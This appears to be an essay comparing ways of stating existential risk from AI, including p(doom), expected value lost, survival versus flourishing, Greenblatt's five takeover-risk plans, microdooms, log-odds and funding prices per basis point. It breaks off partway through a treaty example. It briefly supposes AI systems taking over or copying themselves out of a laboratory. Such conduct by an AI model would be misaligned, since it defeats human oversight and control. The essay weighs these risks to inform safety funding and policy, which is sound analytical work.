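Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use "existential hope" to mean the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which the future is worth much more in expectation than before. The reverse is an existential catastrophe, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Eucatastrophe" was J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because it may have greatly raised the expected value of the planet's future.

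They arrived at this by considering a world dictatorship with a slight chance of escape. The takeover is a disaster, but not a permanent one if people later escape. Their definition counts the takeover as a catastrophe and the escape as a eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape is 1%, escaping makes the expected value of the future about a hundred times as high.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that hope and risk are often the same thing under two names. Suppose friendly superintelligence would make the future worth 100, carrying on without it would make the future worth 10, and extinction would make it worth nothing. Whether success or failure would be a dramatic change depends on how likely success already was:

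| Chance of success beforehand | Expected value | Change if it succeeds | Change if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | Multiplied by 9 | Down 8% |
| 50% | 55 | Up 82% | Down 82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | Up 5% | Down 90% |

If the chance of success is 50%, anything that raises it both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. At 95%, people already expect success, so only failure would be a catastrophe. At 1%, only success would be a surprise, and it makes more sense to talk of hope. "Existential hope" is therefore a more natural term for people who think success is unlikely than for optimists.

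In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt's examples of raising existential hope include government that plans for the long term and a society where it is normal to care about avoiding suffering. He notes that part of the benefit of better government might be lower existential risk afterwards. Greaves leaves open how much anyone can make eucatastrophes more likely, and a large possible gain isn't worth much if nobody can affect its probability.

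### Does the new number help anyone choose?

A low p(doom) can make every other outcome sound fine, and reporting the probability of a good outcome instead would fix that. The headline would still be vague, because Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether losing power to AI counts as doom, could just as easily disagree about whether it counts as good. Grading futures by their value would be more precise than sorting them into good and bad, but people would then have to agree on the grades.

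The probability of a good outcome is also a total, so an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe hides the difference between Nora and Felix as much as a 20% risk does. Christiano's estimates include the efforts he expects people to make. He put the chance that human-built AI takes over at 15% with those efforts and about 50% without any, though he doubted that "no effort" was a clear enough condition. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than their overall figure.

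The new headline isn't reliably more cheerful, either. The probability of a good outcome is at most one minus p(doom), and it is lower if some possible futures are neither good nor catastrophic. With Christiano's figures, someone who worries that a 20% chance of mass death discourages people would have to tell them instead that the chance of a good outcome is at most 54%. When both numbers are bleak, an improvement may sound bigger as a higher chance of a good outcome than as a lower risk. But in Elga and colleagues' experiment, describing risks as chances of survival didn't help people divide their budgets any better.

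## Would the expected share of future value lost be a better measure?

Instead of sorting futures into good and bad, people could grade them. Give extinction a grade of 0 and the best future humanity could attain a grade of 100%. A future earns 50% if a guarantee of it would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. The expected share of value lost is then

1 − (expected value of the future ÷ value of the best attainable future)

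Someone might see a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of a future worth 90% of the best attainable value. They would then expect 0.8 × 90% = 72% of that value, and so expect to lose 28%.

### How much less is "drastically less"?

A reader of Bensinger's (2021) *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* proposed using this measure. Bensinger had surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, out of about 117 invited. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems weren't doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

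One respondent found the phrase "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a ruined world or a future far better than the present but drastically worse than it could have been. The respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and would have given a lower figure for ruin alone.

Readers disagreed about the cut-off too. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of the future's value as an existential catastrophe, while Toby Ord would require a loss of about nine tenths or more. Someone certain that humanity will lose 40% of the future's value because of AI should answer 100% by Bensinger's standard and 0% by Ord's. Their expected share of value lost is 40% in both cases.

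The reader suggested asking for that share directly. Bensinger had left the cut-off vague because many AI disasters would destroy nearly everything of value, but agreed that a number would have made it easier to calculate expected value. The same reader also proposed asking for the probability of losing more than 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The answers would narrow down the expected share, because

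expected share lost = ∫₀¹ P(share lost > x) dx

Suppose someone answers 60%, 40%, 25%, 15% and 10%. If no future is worse than extinction, their expected share of future value lost must be between 21% and 34%.

### Three forecasters

The new measure can rank people's pessimism in the opposite order from p(doom). Irene and Omar both fear extinction, while Petra fears an AI takeover that would preserve half of the future's value. A takeover could preserve that much because the AI systems in charge might treat people well or have worthwhile lives of their own.

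| | Irene | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Value if doom happens | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Value otherwise | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Expected share lost | 14.5% | 73% | 23% |
| Share lost if doom became impossible | 5% | 70% | 5% |

Petra has the highest p(doom), but Omar expects more than three times as much future value to be lost as she does. Most of the loss he expects comes from futures in which humanity survives but does badly, so even a perfect defence against extinction would reduce that loss by only 3 percentage points.

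By Omar's estimates, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% adds 0.01 × 30% = 0.3 points of expected value. Raising the value of a surviving future from 30% to 31% adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points, three times as much. By Irene's estimates, the two changes add about the same amount. A funder who heard only that both had a p(doom) of 10% would miss this difference.

### Losing what you expected

Omar's position also shows why the expected share lost differs from the probability of an existential catastrophe, even when people define catastrophe by value. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves would define one by the loss of expected value, but adds that the loss must be permanent. An event C causes a large enough loss if

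E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given immediate, painless extinction)]

where α might be 90%, though Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Many writers speak of humanity's lost "potential" instead. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse destroys hardly any of it. If it means what humanity would achieve by acting as well as possible, a dictatorship may also destroy very little, because people could still act that way, even though they won't. Greaves concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to expected value.

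Suppose humanity settles into a future worth 30% of the best attainable value. Irene had expected 85.5%, so this is a loss of about 65% of the value she expected, which counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. Omar had expected 27%, so for him it is a slight improvement. Omar can therefore expect humanity to miss 73% of the best attainable value and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 10%.

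The expected share lost can also rise when people learn of damage that has already happened. Greaves imagines people who hope to overthrow a dictatorship and then discover that AI has made it permanent. Their expectations fall sharply then, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Someone who tracks the measure from year to year would need to separate such discoveries from new damage.

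### The area under the curve

To grade a whole future, one has to add up what happens in it. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average value per year, v̄, multiplied by the number of years, τ. If v₀ is the yearly value now and vₑ the yearly value at the end, small changes to the curve have these effects when humanity's end date is fixed:

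| Change | What it does | Approximate value gained |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Humanity reaches every stage δ years sooner | (vₑ − v₀) × δ |
| Speed-up | Progress is permanently 1% faster | (vₑ − v̄) × 1% of τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount g | g × τ |
| Enhancement | Every year is 1% better | 1% of v̄ × τ |

Ord compares these changes with preventing an extinction-level disaster. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80 = 1.0125, the same as making every future year 1.25% better.

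On this view, delay sacrifices little of the future's value. If humanity lasts a million years and spends most of them at a high level, reaching that level ten years later loses about one part in 100,000 of the total. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival from 80% to just 80.0008%. In Bostrom's calculations for people now alive, waiting does much more harm, because many of them would die during the delay.

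An advancement can even do harm if humanity's own technology will eventually destroy it, because reaching every stage sooner may also bring the end sooner. Humanity would then lose some years at today's level. Ord adds that faster progress could still help if it skipped some of the danger or improved safety more than it improved dangerous technology.

An improvement counts in full only if it is permanent. If later generations would have made it anyway, the benefit lasts only until then. Preventing extinction easily meets this condition. Improving society's values meets it only if those values would otherwise have stayed worse for a very long time, perhaps because AI helped somebody entrench them.

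### Survive or flourish?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity is in something like Omar's position. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, treats the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one.

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for S, the probability of survival, and 10% for F, the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future, so the expected share lost is 92%. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 90% = 72 percentage points, or 36 times as much.

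That ratio equals the odds S/(1 − S) divided by the odds F/(1 − F), so it grows quickly as S rises and F falls. It is 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. The difference is smaller if we compare equal small increases in S and F. With MacAskill's figures, raising F by one percentage point adds as much value as raising S by eight.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a very happy world might miss most of the value it could have had, so F could be as low as 10%. They imagine a hundred billion happy people who live freely, at peace and amid restored nature. These people might still mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences, or stay in one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more.

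To show how one flaw could matter so much, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors. A future with four perfect factors and one of 0.03 is then worth only 3% of the maximum. If five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 1/32, or about 3%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the conclusion isn't intuitive. If they are right, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to impose it on other people.

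F can be large even if the target is small. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are many aeroplanes because people design them. F therefore depends on whether future people try to create what is most valuable, and on whether those who do can bargain successfully with everyone else.

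### Is flourishing too hard to influence?

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that flourishing may be hard to improve, and he claims only that its priority is roughly comparable to that of survival. With his figures, a donor should prefer survival if a dollar spent on it adds more than eight times as many points to S as a dollar spent on flourishing adds to F. The 36-fold difference compares complete solutions to the two problems, which no donor can buy.

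*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a reader's review, questions whether anyone can predict which actions would raise F. For example, a treaty on dividing up space might help, or it might prevent a better one that superintelligence could later help write. This is a serious problem for a donor. A project to stop an engineered plague may fail, but it is clear which outcome would be better.

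Another reader objected that surviving this century isn't enough, because humanity could destroy itself in the next. That risk lowers the value of surviving this century, but it also lowers the value of improving the future afterward, so MacAskill's comparison between the two stays the same. The objection does suggest that lasting safety might be a better goal than either.

S and F may also be connected. MacAskill notes that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably worse coordinated than most, and so less likely to flourish. If the worlds a safety project saves reach only 5% of the best attainable value instead of 10%, eliminating the risk adds 1 point instead of 2.

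### The death of 97% of people

One could also measure the expected share of people who die, as Bostrom allows in a footnote on p(doom). A 97% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as the certain death of 97% of people.

The commenter objected that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble worse than the killing. If such a person would accept the gamble, they should also accept the killing, but hardly anyone would. To remove other differences between the two cases, the commenter imagined choosing the survivors at random, or in whole groups of family and friends. Bostrom replied that a random choice would give everyone equal chances but very unequal lives, and that some people care about equality in both.

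The expected share of value lost does distinguish the two cases. If 97% of today's population died, about 250 million people would remain. If they had a 90% chance of eventually building as good a civilisation as humanity would otherwise have had, the expected loss of long-run value would be about 10%, compared with 97% for the gamble.

But someone who only wanted to minimise the share of value lost would rather see 97% of people killed than run an 11% risk of extinction. Over a million years, even a completely wasted century is only a ten-thousandth of the time, so the deaths of eight billion people barely affect the total. Ord warns that his framework covers only value and leaves out unbreakable moral rules. A rule against mass killing is an obvious one to add.

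### The best future as a yardstick

People can disagree about the share lost because they compare the future with different ideals. Bensinger tried to prevent this in his first question. He asked respondents to imagine a world that made a huge effort on safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI, and told them not to compare the future with a perfect program handed down by God. One respondent answered 50% to the second question, partly because they counted worlds that never develop AI good enough to bring about a near-best future. They would have said about 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

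Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go as their best feasible future. In their five-factor example, that future scores about 0.64, and the average surviving future achieves 4.9% of that score. Using the 99.9th percentile would raise the figure to 6.5%, while comparing the average with a perfect score of 1 would lower it to 3.1%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that if a future's value is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future could be less than 10⁻²⁰ as good as a near-best one, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. The average would be that small, but the 99.99th percentile, which defines the "best feasible" future, shrinks too. With 100 factors, the average is about a tenth of that percentile, but with 200 it is hundreds of thousands of times greater, because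 it depends almost entirely on even rarer futures. The share of value lost would then be a huge negative number, so a percentile can't always be the standard for measuring the loss.

For someone with a single view of ethics, changing the estimate of the best attainable value changes the reported share lost but not the choice between options, because every option's value is divided by the same number. It can change the choice of someone who averages these shares over several ethical views. Suppose policy X achieves 60% of the best attainable value on one view and 1% on another, while policy Y achieves 50% and 20%. With equal weight on each view, Y wins by 35% to 30.5%. If the second view's best future turns out to be five times better than previously thought, the policies' shares on that view fall to 0.2% and 4%, and X wins by 30.1% to 27%, even though neither policy has changed.

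### Worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than no future. The same review criticizes multiplying positive factors because it leaves out worlds full of suffering animals or abused digital minds. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a LessWrong post about the series, called it dangerous to assume that every kind of survival is better than extinction. MacAskill counts enormous suffering as a failure to flourish, but his essays mostly discuss how to improve good futures.

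The formula can handle such futures if it allows negative grades. Suppose Dara sees a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, and otherwise expects 95% of the attainable value. The bad future loses 200% of that value, so Dara's expected loss is 0.05 × 200% + 0.95 × 5% = 14.75%. This is close to Irene's 14.5%, although Dara expects no extinction and might have little use for Irene's precautions.

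Dara's figure also depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. Dara's expected loss rises to about 30% if the terrible future counts 4 times as much, and to about 60% if it counts 10 times as much.

### Facts mixed with ethics

Irene and Omar might agree on every prediction about AI, including a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a happy, peaceful civilisation on Earth. Irene values that civilisation at 95% of the best possible future because people there live well. Omar values it at 30% because he thinks it should have spread to other stars. Irene's expected loss would then be 14.5% and Omar's 73%. This gap would come entirely from their ethics, so no evidence about AI could close it.

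Even the grade of zero is open to dispute. Greaves notes that extinction may not be enormously bad on views that give great priority to preventing suffering, or on some views on which only effects on particular people matter. People who hold such views would need another benchmark for catastrophe. p(doom) also involves ethical judgements, since somebody has to decide what counts as doom, but two people who define it as "everyone dies" can then argue about the facts.

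A large expected loss can also make the future sound worse than the speaker expects it to be. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best attainable value sounds barren, though it might be our own world without any of its pain. Similarly, "We expect to lose 92% of the future's value" could make a reader picture ruins when the speaker mostly expects a pleasant civilisation that could have been far better. Stating S and F separately would prevent that misunderstanding and show a donor whether the speaker worries more about extinction or a disappointing survival.

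Separate figures still wouldn't show what to do about either worry. Suppose Nora and Felix, who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, think a catastrophe would leave nothing of value and that humanity would otherwise achieve 95% of the value it could. Both then have an S of 80%, an F of 95% and an expected loss of 24%. Making coordination certain would cut Nora's expected loss to 5% but leave Felix's at 24%.

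## Can the risk be stated as the difference a policy or project makes?

Nora and Felix both have a p(doom) of 20%, but their disagreement would show if each reported the risk with coordination, the risk without it, and the difference between the two risks. Yudkowsky's "action-conditional doom" requires figures like these.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anyone who believes this has good reason to give a separate probability for each course of action people might take, but Amodei gives a single range of 10% to 25%.

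### Five plans

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has given separate figures. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five responses to the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals take over. Each needs less political will than the one before:

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with AI progress slow and controlled |
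| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. That is a difference of 68 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 91%.

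A total would not show this difference, as in the treaty example. If only Plans A and E were possible, an official who gave Plan A a 10% chance would get a total of 68%, and one who gave it a 90% chance would get 14%. Both should still want Plan A equally.

Greenblatt also helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, gives the authors' estimate that something like this plan has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. He also thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies keep racing as they do now.

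Losing control of AI and total catastrophe are different events, so subtracting 15% from "more likely than not" doesn't give the benefit of the plan. People might lose control and still live fairly well, or keep control and destroy themselves in a war. The 15% doesn't necessarily conflict with Greenblatt's 7%, since the 7% covers only AI takeover. A forecaster can compare plans only by using the same definition of disaster for all of them.

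Separate figures also show where people disagree. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who also helped write the scenario, reads Amodei as believing that the right choices within America could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. They disagree about the risk under an American slowdown, and neither man's p(doom) would reveal that. Some sceptics think that even a slow, controlled approach would go badly by default, so they would put the risk under Plan A far above 7%.

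A list of plans can also leave out an important one. A reader of *AI 2040* complained that it has no scenario in which the American government takes over the AI companies, although the political motives for doing so are strong. A government considering a takeover needs an estimate for that plan, and can't get one by averaging the estimates for the plans on either side of it.

### Where should the effort go?

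Greenblatt concludes from the likelihood and riskiness of each plan that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which are neither the safest nor the most dangerous. The total risk weights the risk under each plan by the chance that people follow it, so people can lower it either by making a plan less risky or by making a safer plan more likely.

Making a plan safer lowers the total risk in proportion to the plan's chance of happening. A technique that lowers the risk under one plan by 5 points lowers the total by 2 points if the plan has a 40% chance of happening, but by only half a point if it has a 10% chance. *AI 2040*'s estimates imply that catastrophes under its plan contribute between 0.05 × 15% = 0.75 and 0.20 × 15% = 3 points to the total. Even research that made the plan perfectly safe couldn't lower the total by more than 3 points. Plan E has plenty of risk to remove, but hardly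 anyone would be there to use the research. Plans C and D avoid both problems, and they depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies, which is why Greenblatt emphasises those people.

The other way is to make a safer plan more likely. By Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.01 × 68 = 0.68 percentage points. To achieve the same reduction by working on a plan that has a 40% chance of being followed, a researcher would have to lower the risk under that plan by 1.7 points. A gifted diplomat could therefore accept all of Greenblatt's estimates and still work on Plan A. Greenblatt also thinks that people facing Plan E should concentrate on building political will.

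### Basis points and microdooms

Most projects change the risk by much less than a percentage point, so people who compare them use smaller units. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a 1 in 10,000 chance. A microdoom is a 1 in a million chance of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms. With 8.3 billion people alive, averting one microdoom of extinction saves 8,300 lives in expectation. Nora's efforts would avert 0.8 microdooms.

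Three simple models from the Effective Altruism Forum estimate how many microdooms one AI safety career averts. All three start with a field of 350 people.

The first supposes that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The next person to join then lowers the risk by

20 points × ln(351/350)/ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005 points

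which is about 50 microdooms. The second model supposes that growing to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points, with each newcomer contributing equally. That gives about 10 microdooms each. The third supposes that the existing 350 people are already removing 10 points of risk, and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the person in the middle averts only 31.

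These results depend almost entirely on the guessed figures of 10 or 20 points. If the existing field removes 1 point instead of 10, every figure in the third model falls to a tenth of its value. The models are still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who thinks the whole field has removed a tenth of a point can't also think that its 350 members avert 286 microdooms each on average.

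Supporters of microdooms argue that the unit lets donors compare projects without first agreeing on how many people will ever live. Whether the future holds 10²⁰ people or 10⁴⁰, a project that averts 20 microdooms is twice as good as one that averts 10. A commenter pointed out that donors could still disagree because a microdoom refers to the risk over all time. Suppose a project raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by 1,000 in a million. That averts 1,000 microdooms if no danger follows, but only 10 if humanity has a 1% chance of surviving later dangers.

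Another commenter wanted a basis point to mean a ten-thousandth of the difference in value between a catastrophic future and a near-best one. Donors could then use the same unit for projects that improve the future without making extinction less likely. But the unit would depend on what the best future is, which people disagree about.

### Counting in log-odds

Pessimists may find basis points discouraging, because even brilliant research adds very few of them when survival looks almost hopeless. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", posted on April Fools' Day in 2022, urges readers to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. It measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, which avoids this problem because doubling the odds always adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%.

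*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) had already noted that log-odds stretch out differences between probabilities near zero and one. Reducing the probability of extinction from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the odds of survival, though the change looks trivial as a percentage.

One commenter disliked most of Yudkowsky's essay but defended the unit, because it helps people with very different p(doom)s agree about how good a piece of work is. The commenter imagined a great success in alignment research. Someone who had put the risk at 20% might lower it to 10%, while someone who had put it at 99% might lower it to 98%:

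| Measure | From 20% to 10% | From 99% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 1% |
| Bits | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If they described the success as a halving of the risk, they would seem to disagree enormously. In bits they nearly agree.

The commenter also gave a model in which this happens exactly. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold θ. Nobody knows what quality researchers will reach, but it follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with average μ and spread s. Then

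log-odds of success = (μ − θ)/s

Work that raises the average quality by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds wherever the threshold is. Two people who disagree only about how hard alignment is will therefore agree on how much the work adds. Another commenter compared them to plane crash survivors swimming to shore, who can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the shore is near and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away.

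But another commenter showed that log-odds make a poor final goal. Suppose humanity can have either a 0.5% chance of survival or a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin toss is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds are the same as those of a 0.32% chance, so someone who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. They might also refuse free information. Learning a fact that would move their estimate from 0.55% to either 0.1% or 1% would lower their average log-odds, even though it harmed nobody.

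One person replied by defending log-odds as a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more bets should risk only a fraction of their money on each, and similarly, someone who expects many chances to improve the odds a little should take them and avoid desperate gambles. That is sensible for a researcher planning a career, but a government choosing once between the two options above should take the coin toss.

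### One project, three starting risks

Putting a price on a project shows how much the choice of unit can matter to a funder. Suppose a $500 million project would lower the risk from 50% to 49%. That is a fall of 100 basis points, a relative reduction of 2%, or a fall of 0.04 in the natural log-odds of catastrophe. Now suppose the funder learns that the starting risk was really 5% or 95%. What the project achieves depends on which of the three measures stays the same:

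| Starting risk | If it always removes 100 basis points | If it always removes 2% of the risk | If it always lowers log-odds by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 basis points, at $5 million each | 10, at $50 million each | 19, at $27 million each |
| 50% | 100, at $5 million each | 100, at $5 million each | 100, at $5 million each |
| 95% | 100, at $5 million each | 190, at $2.6 million each | 19, at $26 million each |

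If a project lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is equally good value for money whatever the starting risk. If it removes a fixed share of the risk, it is 19 times as good a buy at 95% as at 5%. If it shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, it is the best buy at 50%, and about five times worse at 5% or 95%. In that last case, an optimist who puts the risk at 5% and a pessimist who puts it at 95% could both turn down a project that someone who puts it at 50% should fund.

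People often have evidence about the share of the risk a project removes rather than the number of basis points. Engineers might find that a new monitor catches half of the dangerous actions that the old one missed. To turn that into basis points, they need to know how likely those actions were to cause a catastrophe, which brings back much of the uncertainty in p(doom). It would help if everyone who claimed that a project averts a certain number of basis points also gave the starting risk they assumed.

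### What does a basis point cost?

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, tried to work out how much a donor should pay for a basis point. The charity evaluator SoGive had commissioned the work a few years earlier. Nobody can run a randomised trial on existential risk, because that would take several copies of the world, so NunoSempere used three rough calculations:

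| Purpose | Calculation | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly if a project is cheaper than this | Divide all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by the whole risk (7% to 30%) | About $5.4 million |
| Compare a project with AI safety research | Take 300 to 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year for 3 to 7 years, and divide by the 0.01 to 2 points of risk they have removed | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
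| Reject a project that is dearer than this | Pay 10 to 100 million people $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years to bring a 100% risk down to zero | About $3 billion |

The first price depends directly on the level of risk. Donors with $9 billion who wanted to remove a 7% risk could pay up to $12.9 million per basis point, but only $3 million if the risk were 30%. When the risk is higher, donors should pay less per basis point, because they have more risk to remove with the same money.

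The second price spans a factor of about 700, mostly because nobody knows how much risk AI safety researchers have removed. Its average is also misleading. Across NunoSempere's simulations, the average cost is $94 billion per basis point and the median is $27 million, because in a few runs the research achieves almost nothing. A donor with a fixed budget wants to know how much risk a dollar removes on average. In the same simulations, $1 million removes an average of 0.136 basis points, which is equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point.

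NunoSempere left out the possibility that the AI safety community has increased the risk, though people connected to it helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. SoGive's editors also suspected that the community had removed more risk than NunoSempere's inputs assumed, with fewer people and shorter careers, but that each person cost more.

Other published prices are much higher. Linch, an Effective Altruism Forum user, suggested $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another user, Khorton, suggested $3.5 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion for saving the world, which is $20 billion per basis point. NunoSempere once answered "upwards of $70B".

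Much of this spread comes from confusing what a basis point is worth with what a donor should pay for it. If a good global health charity can save a life for about $5,000, then saving 830,000 lives is worth about $4 billion, close to Khorton's figure. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety should use a price like that, but one who has already chosen AI safety should look for the cheapest basis points. NunoSempere would have paid $6,000 for a good pair of headphones, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, an AI project that costs $1 billion per basis point might beat malaria nets and still be a much worse buy than one that costs $27 million.

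### Effects measured in days

Some policies mainly provide more time, so their effects are easier to estimate in days than in basis points of risk. For example, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

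The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay has so little effect partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which companies couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's team expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The team expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. For this longer wait, the team generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to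 a model. All of these estimates are medians with a lot of uncertainty.

On these estimates, a two-week wait has more effect than a six-week delay, so ranking them by length would give the wrong order. Converting days of delay into a change in risk requires knowing how fast extra time makes AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, a delay of two and a half days removes about 0.07% of the risk. That is 3.6 basis points if the risk is 50%, and 0.4 if it is 5%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same delay removes about a third of a basis point from a 50% risk. A two-month delay would remove 87 basis points from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

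The timing of the extra days also matters. If Bostrom is right that safety work will go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, a week gained then could lower the risk more than a month gained now would.

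## How can the effect of a policy on the risk be estimated?

Greenblatt's 7% and 75% are one person's judgement, and most prices per basis point also start from a guess. One way to do better is to ask many knowledgeable people for the risk with a policy and the risk without it. The fullest attempt so far, from 2025, concerns biological weapons and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants then answered again under 13 scenarios about what large language models (LLMs) could do, and under scenarios with safeguards. The median expert's answers included these:

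| Situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop people tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law making sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. By these figures, they would cut the risk in the influenza scenario by about two-thirds. A minister who heard only the 0.3% would not know that the safeguards could reduce the risk this much.

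The conditional answers also stayed current for longer than the baseline. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers soon found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. An expert who gave a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5% can't have thought this was more than 20% likely to happen in time, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The finding made that expert's baseline out of date, but not the 1.5%, which was an estimate of the risk if AI had this capability.

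The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% can't be attributed to that one capability alone, though. An expert told that AI had matched the virologists years early would probably conclude that AI was improving faster in general, and would raise their estimate of the risk for that reason too. The fall to 0.4% has a similar problem, because a country that makes companies screen DNA orders probably takes other precautions against epidemics.

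### A good treaty that looks bad

In the worst case, a comparison of two conditional probabilities can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose warning signs, such as AI systems copying themselves out of a laboratory, appear in half of all possible worlds:

| | Warning signs | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Risk without a treaty | 40% | 10% |
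| Risk with a treaty | 30% | 5% |

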